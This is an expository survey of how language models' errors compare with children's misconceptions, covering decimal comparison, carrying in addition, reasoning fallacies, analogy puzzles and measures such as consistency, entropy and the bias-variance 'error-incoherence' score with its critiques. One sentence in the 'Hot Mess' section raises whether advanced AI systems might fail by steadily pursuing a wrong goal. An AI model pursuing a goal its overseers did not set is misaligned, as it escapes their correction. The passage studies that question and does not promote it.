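A pupil using the whole-number rule compares 63 with 8, then 8 with 7, then 45 with 4, and gets only the last pair right. A pupil who understands decimals gets all three right. A pupil who guesses has no fixed pattern, but will match any given pattern of right and wrong answers one time in eight. With five pairs of each kind instead of one, the chance of a match falls to about one in 33,000.

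Nicholson and colleagues used a test with 24 pairs of decimals, divided into six kinds, which had helped researchers identify about a dozen misconceptions. In one kind, the decimals have equal length, such as 0.4 and 0.3. Pupils who treat these as fractions get them wrong, because 1/4 is smaller than 1/3.

Even with 24 pairs, the experts' rules left 337 pupils unclassified, about one in seven. Nicholson and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that gave each pupil an 11 per cent chance of a careless mistake on each item. It classified all but 66 of the 337, most often as pupils who understand decimals. But the experts thought that careless mistakes happened only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, and a model that allows for enough of them can fit almost any set of answers to some rule.

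### Did models follow the whole-number rule?

*Number Cookbook* (2024) mentions 9.11 > 9.9 as a surprising error from models that could solve far harder problems. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to the way models receive numbers. 9.11 is often split into "9", "." and "11", and on this account the model compares 11 with 9. Such a model would be following the whole-number rule, so it should also judge 4.63 to be larger than 4.8. A model that treated the numbers as software versions would give the same answers, since version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. To separate these explanations, we could ask the model to compare lengths in metres and see whether the errors disappear.

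Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 9.8 and 9.11. The model was always wrong when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", and always right when the prompt simply ended with "Answer:". Sandoval also tried four other pairs. The whole-number rule predicts an error on all five, but with the "Q:" and "A:" labels the model missed only two, 9.8 against 9.11 and 10.9 against 10.11. It was right about 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25. (These results come from Sandoval's table; the text gives a higher share of affected pairs.)

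So this model probably wasn't following the whole-number rule. Both failures involve a number ending in .11, which might be a clue, but five pairs are too few to tell. The splitting of numbers can't fully explain the failures either, because the model got the same numbers wrong in one layout and right in the other. When Sandoval copied part of the model's internal activity from the layout that worked into the one that failed, the answer was corrected, and copying in the other direction caused the error.

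The 9.11 error is now mostly of historical interest. People have written about that pair so often that a current model could have learned the answer to that one question, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how the model compares decimals. A test should use pairs that have not been widely discussed.

### Faulty procedures in addition

Pupils add from right to left, so they know about each carry before they need it. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out whether a carry will come from columns it hasn't reached. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposed that models look only one column ahead. If the digits in that column add up to 10 or more, there will be a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there won't. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the next column to the right, so a model that looks only one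 column ahead has to guess.

They tested the rule on five kinds of sum, with 100 examples of each.

| Example | Digits in the tens column | Prediction for the hundreds digit |
|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | 3 + 2 = 5 | right |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | 3 + 2 = 5 | right |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 5 + 6 = 11 | right |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 4 + 5 = 9 | guess |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 5 + 4 = 9 | guess |

The last kind of sum is the most informative because it involves no carrying. A model that only had trouble with carrying should get it right, but a model that looks one column ahead should often get it wrong. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B had trouble with the hundreds digit on exactly the two kinds of sum where the rule doesn't determine that digit.

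Baeumel and colleagues also predicted how often the first digit would be right. Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and the rule requires a guess only when the total is 9, which gives 97.4 per cent. The two models scored between 94.6 and 98.0 per cent. But the 19 totals aren't equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits the rule should be right only about 95 per cent of the time. Three of the four scores are higher than that, so the models may do somewhat better than guessing.

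Larger models make mistakes of this kind on longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave each of several models 10,000 sums, with numbers of up to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. They found two common errors. In one, the model shifts a number sideways before adding, as if 555,555 + 123,456 were 5,555,550 + 123,456. In the other, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10, so that 11 + 19 comes to 20. Together these account for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. Bie and colleagues arrived at the two categories by studying the models' mistakes, so the percentages are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

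The shifting error seems to depend partly on how the software splits numbers. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, and on longer sums it did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

The carrying errors look more like slips than bugs. A pupil who believed that a column adding up to 10 needs no carry would make the mistake every time. Bie and colleagues instead found that many of the results roughly fitted a model in which each risky column has the same small chance of error, regardless of the other columns. If that chance is 2 per cent, a sum with 15 such columns will be right 74 per cent of the time. The errors are concentrated in the risky columns but occur at random among them, so sorting them by type doesn't show that the language model follows a false rule.

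*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds a control using problems whose digits suggest a long chain of carries but don't produce one. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but it didn't fall steadily as the chains of carries got longer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every carry adds the same risk of error.

### Fallacies that a theory predicts

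Researchers can also take their list of likely errors from a theory of human reasoning. Suppose a hand of cards contains an ace and a queen, or else a king and a jack, and we learn that it contains an ace. Many people conclude that it contains a queen. This doesn't follow, because the hand could hold a king, a jack and an ace. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) explains the mistake with the erotetic, or question-based, theory of reasoning, according to which people treat the first statement as a question about which situation they are in and the second as the answer.

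Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used this theory to predict the errors of 38 models. Their paper, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. A program randomly altered basic reasoning problems and kept those for which the theory predicted a specific fallacy. The researchers removed 17 faulty problems from the first 400, leaving 383.

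The researchers set the problems in 12 invented scenarios, such as an alchemist studying strange substances, to make it less likely that the models had seen them before. In each prompt, they asked what, if anything, followed, and told the model that the answer might be nothing. Another model translated the replies into formal notation. Software then checked whether each conclusion followed logically and, if it didn't, whether the theory predicts that error.

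For each model, Richardson and colleagues calculated the share of wrong answers that were predicted fallacies. This share tended to be higher for models with higher ratings in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' replies. The rank correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.0265), which leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. Among the 19 models with estimates of training compute, the rank correlation between this share and compute was 0.49.

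The correlation between the models' capability and the share of problems they got right was close to zero. On average they were right 40.6 per cent of the time, ranging from 18.6 to 91.7 per cent. A ceiling effect, which the researchers suggest might be responsible, seems unlikely with an average this low. The scoring may matter more, because it counts any conclusion that follows from the premises as correct, so a model could do well by just repeating a premise.

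The more capable models did not produce significantly more fallacies overall, but the make-up of their errors changed. Richardson and colleagues don't claim that models reason as people do, and they note that stronger models may have trained on more human reasoning, including its fallacies.

The order of the premises gives a sharper test, because it doesn't affect what follows logically but, according to the theory, it does affect how we reason. If we hear about the ace first, we don't yet have a question for it to answer. When the researchers reversed the premises, 20 to 88 per cent of the fallacies became correct answers, depending on the model, and the change was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Some of those answers might have changed if the researchers had asked again in the original order, so the percentages probably overstate the effect of reversal.

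The choice of problems is a larger weakness. The theory predicts a fallacy on all 383 problems, so the study can't show whether models reason correctly where the theory predicts that people do. Siegler's test, by contrast, included items that a child with a false rule should get right, and those items were part of the evidence for the rule.

### The same score with different errors

A model and a group of children can get the same number of answers right and still make different mistakes. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) compared 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four models on letter puzzles. In one type of puzzle, "a b" changes to "a c c", and the task is to change "g h" in the same way. The expected answer is "g i i", because the last letter is replaced by the next letter of the alphabet and doubled.

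The researchers sorted wrong answers by the rule that might have produced them. The answer "g c c" copies the change literally, while "g h h" and "g i" apply only half of it. Across all the puzzles, the children were right 66 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 65 per cent. But GPT-4o gave the literal answer 13 per cent of the time and the children never did. Claude 3.5 most often applied half of the change, in 19 per cent of its answers, compared with 6 per cent of the children's.

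The researchers acknowledge that the literal answer is arguably a valid solution, so it may reflect a different reading of the puzzle. The categories also fit the models' errors better than people's. About two-thirds of the children's errors fell under "other", so we know those errors differed from the models' typical mistakes, but we don't know what the children were doing instead.

The puzzles also used Greek letters and an invented alphabet of symbols. Children and adults did about as well with these as with ordinary letters, but GPT-4o's score fell from 85 per cent with ordinary letters to 48 per cent with symbols. These results are for models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

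Multiple-choice tests let researchers compare models with far more students. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, used 3,202 questions with four options each. When models answering by letter got a question wrong, they picked the students' most common wrong answer 49 to 59 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for a random choice among the wrong options. This overlap doesn't show that models and students share a misconception, because a wrong option may attract both by resembling the right one. The study also didn't test whether a model's errors on different questions fitted the same rule.

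### What differs from testing a child

Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times and measure how likely each wrong answer is, because the model has no memory of earlier attempts. A child would get bored or start to learn from the test. But repeating one item doesn't replace testing more items. Sandoval ran the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 a thousand times in each layout, at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same output every time. We learned more about the rule from the four other pairs than from those thousands of runs.

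Stevenson and colleagues gave each model 55 versions of their test, with the letters shifted along the alphabet, to stand in for 55 participants. The differences between a model's runs show how much its answers depend on the particular letters, but they can't show how individuals differ, because all 55 runs come from the same model.

A model's training data may also include the test, the answers and the research on the misconceptions. New test items help with this, and *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) provides a way to produce them. It turns 101 documented faulty procedures into programs that compute the wrong answer a pupil would give to any new problem. For 408 − 384, a pupil who borrows without reducing the next column gets 124 instead of 24. Chen and colleagues built the programs to test how well models predict pupils' mistakes, but researchers could also use them to predict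 the models' own mistakes.

Even when a problem uses fresh numbers, a model could have learned the faulty procedure from descriptions of it. But reproducing such a procedure seems to be hard. When Chen and colleagues described a misconception to three large models and told them to apply it, the models gave the predicted wrong answer only 47.5 per cent of the time on average.

It is less clear whose rule a test measures with a language model than with a child, because a new prompt can change the model's pattern of errors. It makes more sense to treat the model as the individual, and to credit it with a rule or a stored false belief only if the same errors appear under several prompts. If we instead treated each combination of model and prompt as a separate individual, a rule found with one prompt would predict nothing about the next.

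The choice of prompt needs as much care as the choice of items. Stevenson and colleagues reported results for the best of five prompts. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it may hide errors that appear only with the other four. In Liu and colleagues' study, the largest Qwen model got 435 questions wrong when it chose among lettered options and 1,323 wrong when the researchers scored the text of each option separately.

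Children aren't perfectly consistent either. Nicholson and colleagues note that a pupil can be good at one decimal game and bad at another. But a pupil who thinks 9.11 is larger than 9.8 will probably still think so if "Q:" is removed from the start of the question.

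## Measuring how much of a model's error is systematic

Researchers who test a model on thousands of questions can't read every mistake, so they use a single number to summarise how much its errors repeat. Measures differ in whether the researcher varies the wording or the random sample, and in whether they distinguish between different wrong answers. Two of these measures can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

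### Consistency across rewordings

If a child gets a word problem about 7 + 7 wrong, we can't tell whether the child misunderstood the problem or can't add. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) use this example to explain why a model's accuracy is hard to interpret. They propose also measuring paraphrastic consistency, the probability that a model gets two rewordings of one problem both right or both wrong.

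Let θ be the share of the rewordings of one problem that the model gets right. If we pick two rewordings at random, the model gets both right with probability θ × θ and both wrong with probability (1 − θ) × (1 − θ). These add up to 1 − 2θ(1 − θ). Averaging over all the problems gives

consistency = 1 − 2 × mean of θ(1 − θ)

The quantity θ(1 − θ) is a variance. If we score each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, it is the average squared distance of a problem's scores from their mean. A theorem called the law of total variance splits the variance of all the scores into two parts:

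total variance = mean of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ

The first part comes from the wording and the second from some problems being harder than others. The total variance is A(1 − A), where A is the model's overall accuracy. Dividing the first part by this total gives the share of the variance due to wording.

Suppose two hypothetical models are both right 80 per cent of the time on problems with five rewordings each. Model X gets all five rewordings right on four problems out of five, and all five wrong on the rest. Model Y gets four of the five rewordings right on every problem.

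| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Variance within problems | 0 | 0.16 |
| Variance between problems | 0.16 | 0 |
| Share due to wording | 0% | 100% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.68 |

Model Y's errors look like noisy retrieval, since it can solve every problem in most wordings. Rewording never helps model X, which could mean that it has stored a false belief, or that it lacks the knowledge and always makes the same guess.

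We can't compare the consistency of two models without knowing their accuracy. The lowest possible consistency is 1 − 2A(1 − A), where A is accuracy. This is 0.5 for a model that is right half the time and 0.905 for one that is right 95 per cent of the time, so a score of 0.905 would be good for the first model but the worst possible for the second. The formula also allows the same rewording to be drawn twice. If we require two different rewordings, only 6 of the 10 possible pairs from model Y's five rewordings agree, so its consistency is 0.6. This requirement makes little difference when each problem has many rewordings.

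Srikanth and colleagues applied the measure to tests of everyday reasoning with two possible answers. In one problem, a model reads that a woman is throwing a bowling ball down an alley and getting a strike. It then has to decide whether the strike is more or less likely if the ball lands in the gutter first. Paid workers reworded 1,000 problems, and 7,782 new versions remained after one of the researchers checked every rewording.

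The models are now old. RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained on each task, got 78 to 88 per cent of the reworded problems right, with a consistency of 0.86 to 0.92. By the formulas above, wording accounts for 37 to 45 per cent of the variance in its scores, so a sizeable part of what looked like poor reasoning was sensitivity to phrasing.

Consistency rose with the amount of general text a model had trained on, most steeply up to about 100 million tokens, but fell with extra training on the task itself. With 5 per cent of the task examples or fewer, RoBERTa gave the same answer to every problem, which made it highly consistent but right only about half the time, so high consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge. Its consistency fell as it learned to distinguish the problems.

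On three of the four sets of problems, RoBERTa was more consistent when a program had written the rewordings than when people had. The human rewordings differed more from the originals in vocabulary and grammar, so a test that relies on automatic rewording will probably make a model look more consistent than it is.

### Telling one wrong answer from many

Wrong answers to an open question can differ from one another, which can't happen when a question has only two possible answers. Suppose two models each give fifty wrong answers when asked for the capital of Tanzania. One always answers "Dar es Salaam", and the other divides its answers evenly among Dar es Salaam, Arusha, Mwanza, Tanga and Mbeya. Both have an accuracy of 0 and a consistency of 1, but only the first behaves as we'd expect if it had stored a false belief.

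To separate them, we can use entropy, a measure of how widely answers spread. We sort the replies into groups that give the same answer and write pₖ for the share of replies in group k. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ × ln pₖ

where the sum runs over all the groups and ln is the natural logarithm. The model that always answers "Dar es Salaam" has an entropy of 0, and the one that uses five cities equally has an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61. The unit is the nat. Raising the number e to the power H turns the entropy into an effective number of answers, here 1 and 5.

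The results below are for the three hypothetical models from the first section, each of which gave fifty replies about the capital of Tanzania. "Other" is treated as one answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer throughout | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mostly right, with scattered errors | 0.82 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| No dominant answer | 0.18 | 1.60 | 4.9 |

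A model that always answered "Dodoma" would also have an entropy of 0, so we need the accuracy as well. Calculating the entropy of only the wrong answers can help, though the mostly right model gave just nine wrong answers.

"Dodoma" and "It's Dodoma" mean the same thing, so counting them as two answers would exaggerate the spread. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate uncertainty over meanings, a measure they call semantic entropy. The method of grouping replies can change the result a great deal. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), a language model sorted sets of 20 replies into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. It produced an average of 1.5 groups per set, while a program that grouped the same replies by text similarity produced 6.3.

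The language model that sorted the replies seems to have been reliable. It sorted all 87 artificial sets correctly, including some in which only one reply in 20 disagreed with the rest. When the researchers shuffled the real replies and ran it again, its answer on whether a set contained more than one position stayed the same 92 per cent of the time.

We can also divide entropy between wording and sampling, much as the law of total variance divides variance:

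total entropy = mean entropy within each wording + remainder due to wording

The mostly right model's replies to a single wording have an average entropy of 0.46, and pooling the replies to all five wordings gives 0.60. The difference, calculated before rounding, is 0.13, about a fifth of the total. With only ten replies per wording, chance alone would produce roughly 0.08. Most of this model's variation therefore appears when we repeat the same question, and we can't be sure that rewording adds much. Graham and colleagues use the same split to measure how misleading cues affect answers.

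### Splitting error into bias and variance

Entropy describes all of a model's answers, right or wrong. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, but their method applies to any question with a right answer.

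Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 12, 13 and 14. The squared errors are 4, 9 and 16, which average 9.67. The model's average answer is 13, so its bias, the distance from the average answer to the truth, is 3. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from 13, or 0.67. The two parts add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance
9.67 = 9 + 0.67

Nearly all of this model's error is systematic, because it always answers too high by about the same amount. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one model and vary the random sampling. On multiple-choice questions, they also vary the worked examples in the prompt.

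They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that is variance, taken over a whole set of questions:

error-incoherence = sum of the variances ÷ sum of the errors

A score of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from inconsistency.

The calculation is simplest for pass-or-fail scores, which Hägele and colleagues used for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. If a model's code passes a test in a fraction θ of its runs, the error is 1 − θ, the squared bias is (1 − θ)² and the variance is θ(1 − θ). A test that the model passes 80 per cent of the time has an error of 0.2, the sum of a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16. Srikanth and colleagues average this same variance over problems. If we treat rewording as the source of variation, error-incoherence is 0 for model X and 0.16 ÷ 0.2 = 0.8 for model Y.

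Multiple-choice answers need another method, since there is no average of option A and option C. Here each reply becomes a list of probabilities, one per option. Let f(c) be the probability that a reply gives to option c, and let g be the right option. The central prediction m takes the place of the average answer. To find it, we average ln f(c) over all the replies, raise e to that power, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. Then

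error = mean of −ln f(g)
bias² = −ln m(g)
variance = mean of Σ m(c) × ln(m(c) ÷ f(c))

where the sum runs over the options. The variance measures how far the individual replies lie from the central prediction, and again the two parts add up to the error.

When a reply is just a letter, that option gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues replace 0 with a trillionth. Each wrong reply then adds about 27.6 to the total error, and each right reply adds almost nothing. They also tried a version that uses squared differences between probabilities instead of logarithms, and report similar results.

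### Longer reasoning and scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues collected about 30 replies per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Their tests included GPQA (hard science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and questions about how an AI should behave. They found most consistently that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or, on SWE-bench, took more actions.

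Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. The replies to each GPQA question were therefore split into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was nearly the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for more. Longer replies would then lead to more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model.

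Giving models larger reasoning budgets, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself made answers less consistent, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence. It seems more likely that models reason for longer on questions where their recall is already unreliable.

Averaging gives a more direct test of which errors are systematic. Hägele and colleagues took 320 replies from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in batches of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to batch size, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. The error that remains after averaging many replies is systematic, at least for that way of asking the question.

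### Do larger models make more scattered errors?

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) fell on the easy questions and rose on the hardest group, though the researchers call the rise noisy. Bias and variance both fell with size, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on that group, but the Llama 3 models did not.

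Critics thought the paper made too much of the rise. RobertM pointed out in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that, on some of these tests, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with model size in four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also objected to the measure itself, because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1 even though it hardly ever goes wrong.

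Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure describes the nature of a model's errors, not their number. He accepted that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as coherent. Another author, replying to RobertM, agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between error-incoherence and a model's intelligence as inconsistent.

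Graham and colleagues later objected in more detail. They made up four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original study's code. The table gives their counts and scores, along with the error, squared bias and variance calculated from the formulas.

| Right answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
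| 8 | 1 | 0 | 3.07 | 0.00 | 3.07 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 24.56 | 21.49 | 3.07 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 15.35 | 0.05 | 15.30 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 18.42 | 1.10 | 17.32 | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score for incoherence, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. Both models give their usual answer eight times out of nine and have a variance of 3.07, so the scores differ only because the second model has eight times as much error.

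The bias disappears in the first row because of the way the central prediction combines the replies. Averaging logarithms that are either 0 or about −27.6 makes the most common answer dominate. With eight right replies and one wrong one, the central prediction gives the wrong option a probability of less than one in a billion. It is therefore almost exactly right, and the formula assigns the whole error to variance. In general, if a share *a* of the replies gives the most common answer and a share *g* gives the right one, then approximately

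error = 27.6 × (1 − *g*)
bias² = 27.6 × (*a* − *g*)
variance = 27.6 × (1 − *a*)

The logarithms are only part of the reason for this. With pass-or-fail scores, the error-incoherence of a single test is θ(1 − θ) ÷ (1 − θ), which simplifies to θ, the model's success rate. A model that passes a test nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that fails it nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.1, even though both are equally consistent.

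Over a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of replies that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. On five of them it gives the same wrong answer every time, and on the other five it is right six times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer 20 times and is wrong 70 times, so its error-incoherence is about 0.29. A larger model is right nine times out of ten on all ten questions. It departs from its usual answer 10 times, and those are its only errors, so its error-incoherence is 1. The larger model is more consistent and far more accurate, but its error-incoherence is more than three times as high.

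Graham and colleagues then calculated four other measures for the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models on the hardest fifth of MMLU:

- the entropy of the answers
- how often two replies to the same question disagree
- how often a reply differs from the model's most common answer
- how often the model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right

All four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families, but error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in two of them. The four measures also fell on GPQA.

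This shows that the larger models were steadier, but not that their remaining errors were more systematic, since a model that is right more often has fewer chances to vary. Three of the four measures also don't take the right answer into account, so they would improve even if a model settled on a falsehood. Hägele and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the re-analysis. Sohl-Dickstein's earlier answer to RobertM still addresses part of it, because if a model is right eight times out of nine, its single error is a lapse, and a score of 1 describes that error correctly. But he can't use that answer to defend a trend across models of different sizes, because greater accuracy can raise the score even if the models are no steadier.

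Error-incoherence can also fail to show the cause of a particular mistake. Suppose a model correctly answers "Dodoma" five times out of nine. It scores about 1 whether the other four answers are all "Dar es Salaam" or are four different cities. Repeating "Dar es Salaam" may mean that a stored falsehood is competing with the truth, while naming four different cities may mean that the model guesses whenever recall fails. The entropy of the wrong answers distinguishes these cases (0 for the first and 1.39 for the second), as would a rate of repeated errors.

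### Ambiguity and indifference

All these measures count variation as a fault, but a model can vary its answers without being wrong or confused. Graham and colleagues describe two reasons. One is ambiguity, when a question has more than one reasonable reading. If we ask when Tanzania became independent, a model might answer 1961, the date for the mainland, or 1963, the date for Zanzibar. It could know both dates and still show an entropy of 0.69. If we mark only 1961 as correct, the answers of 1963 look like failures of recall.

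The other is indifference, when a model has to choose but has no reason to prefer any option. Graham and colleagues cite experiments in which models chose which country's citizens to save. The choices seemed to reveal preferences between nations, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Similarly, if a model has no idea which of four answers to a factual question is right but has to pick one, weak associations may decide its answer. High entropy then reflects the question format as much as the model. Letting the model reply that it doesn't know would help separate forced guesses from confusion.

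Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that they hoped would rule out both explanations. Each question either has a clear answer or involves high stakes, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. Models can reply in their own words, so a model that says every time that a question is unclear still counts as consistent. The researchers asked each question 20 times. The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of only 0.06, or about 1.06 effective answers per question. Some models that the researchers had fine-tuned on narrow sets of examples had much higher entropy.

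The low figure for standard models suggests that some of the inconsistency in earlier studies came from the questions. We can't determine how much from this figure, because these questions are also easier to answer consistently, and few of them test obscure facts. The researchers also judged which questions were clear without an independent check. And 20 replies can easily miss a rare answer. If a model gives a contradictory reply 2 per cent of the time, a set of 20 will contain none about two times in three.

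## Wrong answers that repeat across samples and rewordings

A stored falsehood should make a model repeat the same wrong answer, but a default guess or a failure of recall can do the same, as the first section explained. Repetition across random samples is therefore weak evidence of a stored falsehood, while repetition across well-chosen rewordings is stronger. The best evidence comes from asking the model about other claims that would follow if the falsehood were true.

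### Errors that survive resampling

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues measured how common repeated errors are. They recorded a model's answer to each question at temperature zero. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5 and used software to check whether the answers in every pair entailed each other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. They called the error self-consistent only if all 16 answers agreed in this way.

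The low temperature makes this test easier to pass. If a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.8 and the right one with a probability of 0.2 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.94. All 15 samples will then be wrong about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent at temperature 1. Some self-consistent errors may therefore come from models that can give the right answer fairly often. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which the same wrong answer has to make up only half of the samples, and describes models that usually repeat one mistake but sometimes answer correctly.

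Tan and colleagues tested models of nine sizes, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models got larger, but the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Larger models tend to give the same answer more consistently, so some errors that vary in a small model may repeat in a larger one, while others disappear. The self-consistent errors may therefore not be the same falsehoods at every size.

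They also measured how well existing methods detect the two kinds of error. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. Each is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detection method | Varied errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
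| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes of this model and a second one | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy measures variation, so it was bound to fail on errors that Tan and colleagues had selected for their consistency. Its score is below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary and these errors hardly ever do. The probe, a small neural network trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, is more informative. Its lower score suggests that repeated errors look more like right answers inside the model, as we would expect of stored falsehoods. But confident guesses might also look like right answers, and the probe could still often distinguish these errors from the truth.

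The second model helped because repeated errors seldom overlap between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. We would expect more overlap if most repeated errors came from falsehoods that are common on the web. But this is one pair of models, and the Llama model is five times as large, so it probably answers many of the questions correctly. A more useful figure would be how often the two models agreed when both were wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that different models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are systematically correlated, although a short list of options makes chance agreement much more likely.

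Repetition also depends on whether a model reasons before it answers. The Qwen3 models can reply with or without writing out their reasoning first, using the same parameters. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the two modes in two sizes of model, on five sets of mathematics, science and general questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned. For the 8-billion-parameter model on hard science questions, the probability of a match rose from 0.65 to 0.77. The stored content was identical in both modes, so it can't explain the extra repetition.

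### The same question in other words

Resampling can't remove a misleading cue from the prompt. For example, in *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) repeatedly asked a model, "Is 3691 a prime number?" It always said no. When they asked whether the only factors of 3691 were itself and one, it correctly said yes.

In two replies, the model's explanation listed 7 and 13 as divisors of 3691, and in another it listed 7 and 19. Only the answer "no" stayed the same, so the model probably hadn't stored a false factorisation.

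Zhang and colleagues compared resampling with rewording as ways of detecting errors, using the same kind of score as in the table above. On 500 questions about prime numbers, resampling scored 0.66 and rewording 0.99. That gap probably overstates the benefit of rewording, because every number in the test was prime, so a model that said yes to any reworded question would have done perfectly. The test needed some numbers that aren't prime, such as 3689, which is 7 × 17 × 31. On two sets of open questions, where always saying yes can't help, the gap was smaller. Resampling scored 0.74 and 0.71, and rewording scored 0.81 and 0.77.

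Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, established rewording as a test of factual knowledge. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as "Homeland premiered on …" and "Homeland originally aired on …", and had models fill in the blank from a list of possible answers. The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to a pair of patterns 61 per cent of the time. It still did so 48 per cent of the time for facts that it got wrong with every pattern. The same wrong answer to two wordings is therefore only weak evidence that the model has stored a falsehood.

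Newer models are steadier but still sensitive to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on ordinary rewordings of factual and mathematical questions, with no random sampling. Overall accuracy barely changed. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3 per cent of the time with the original wordings and 38.4 per cent by majority vote across all the wordings. The majority result differed from the original one on 14 per cent of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Results could include declining to answer, so not all of these changes were between right and wrong.

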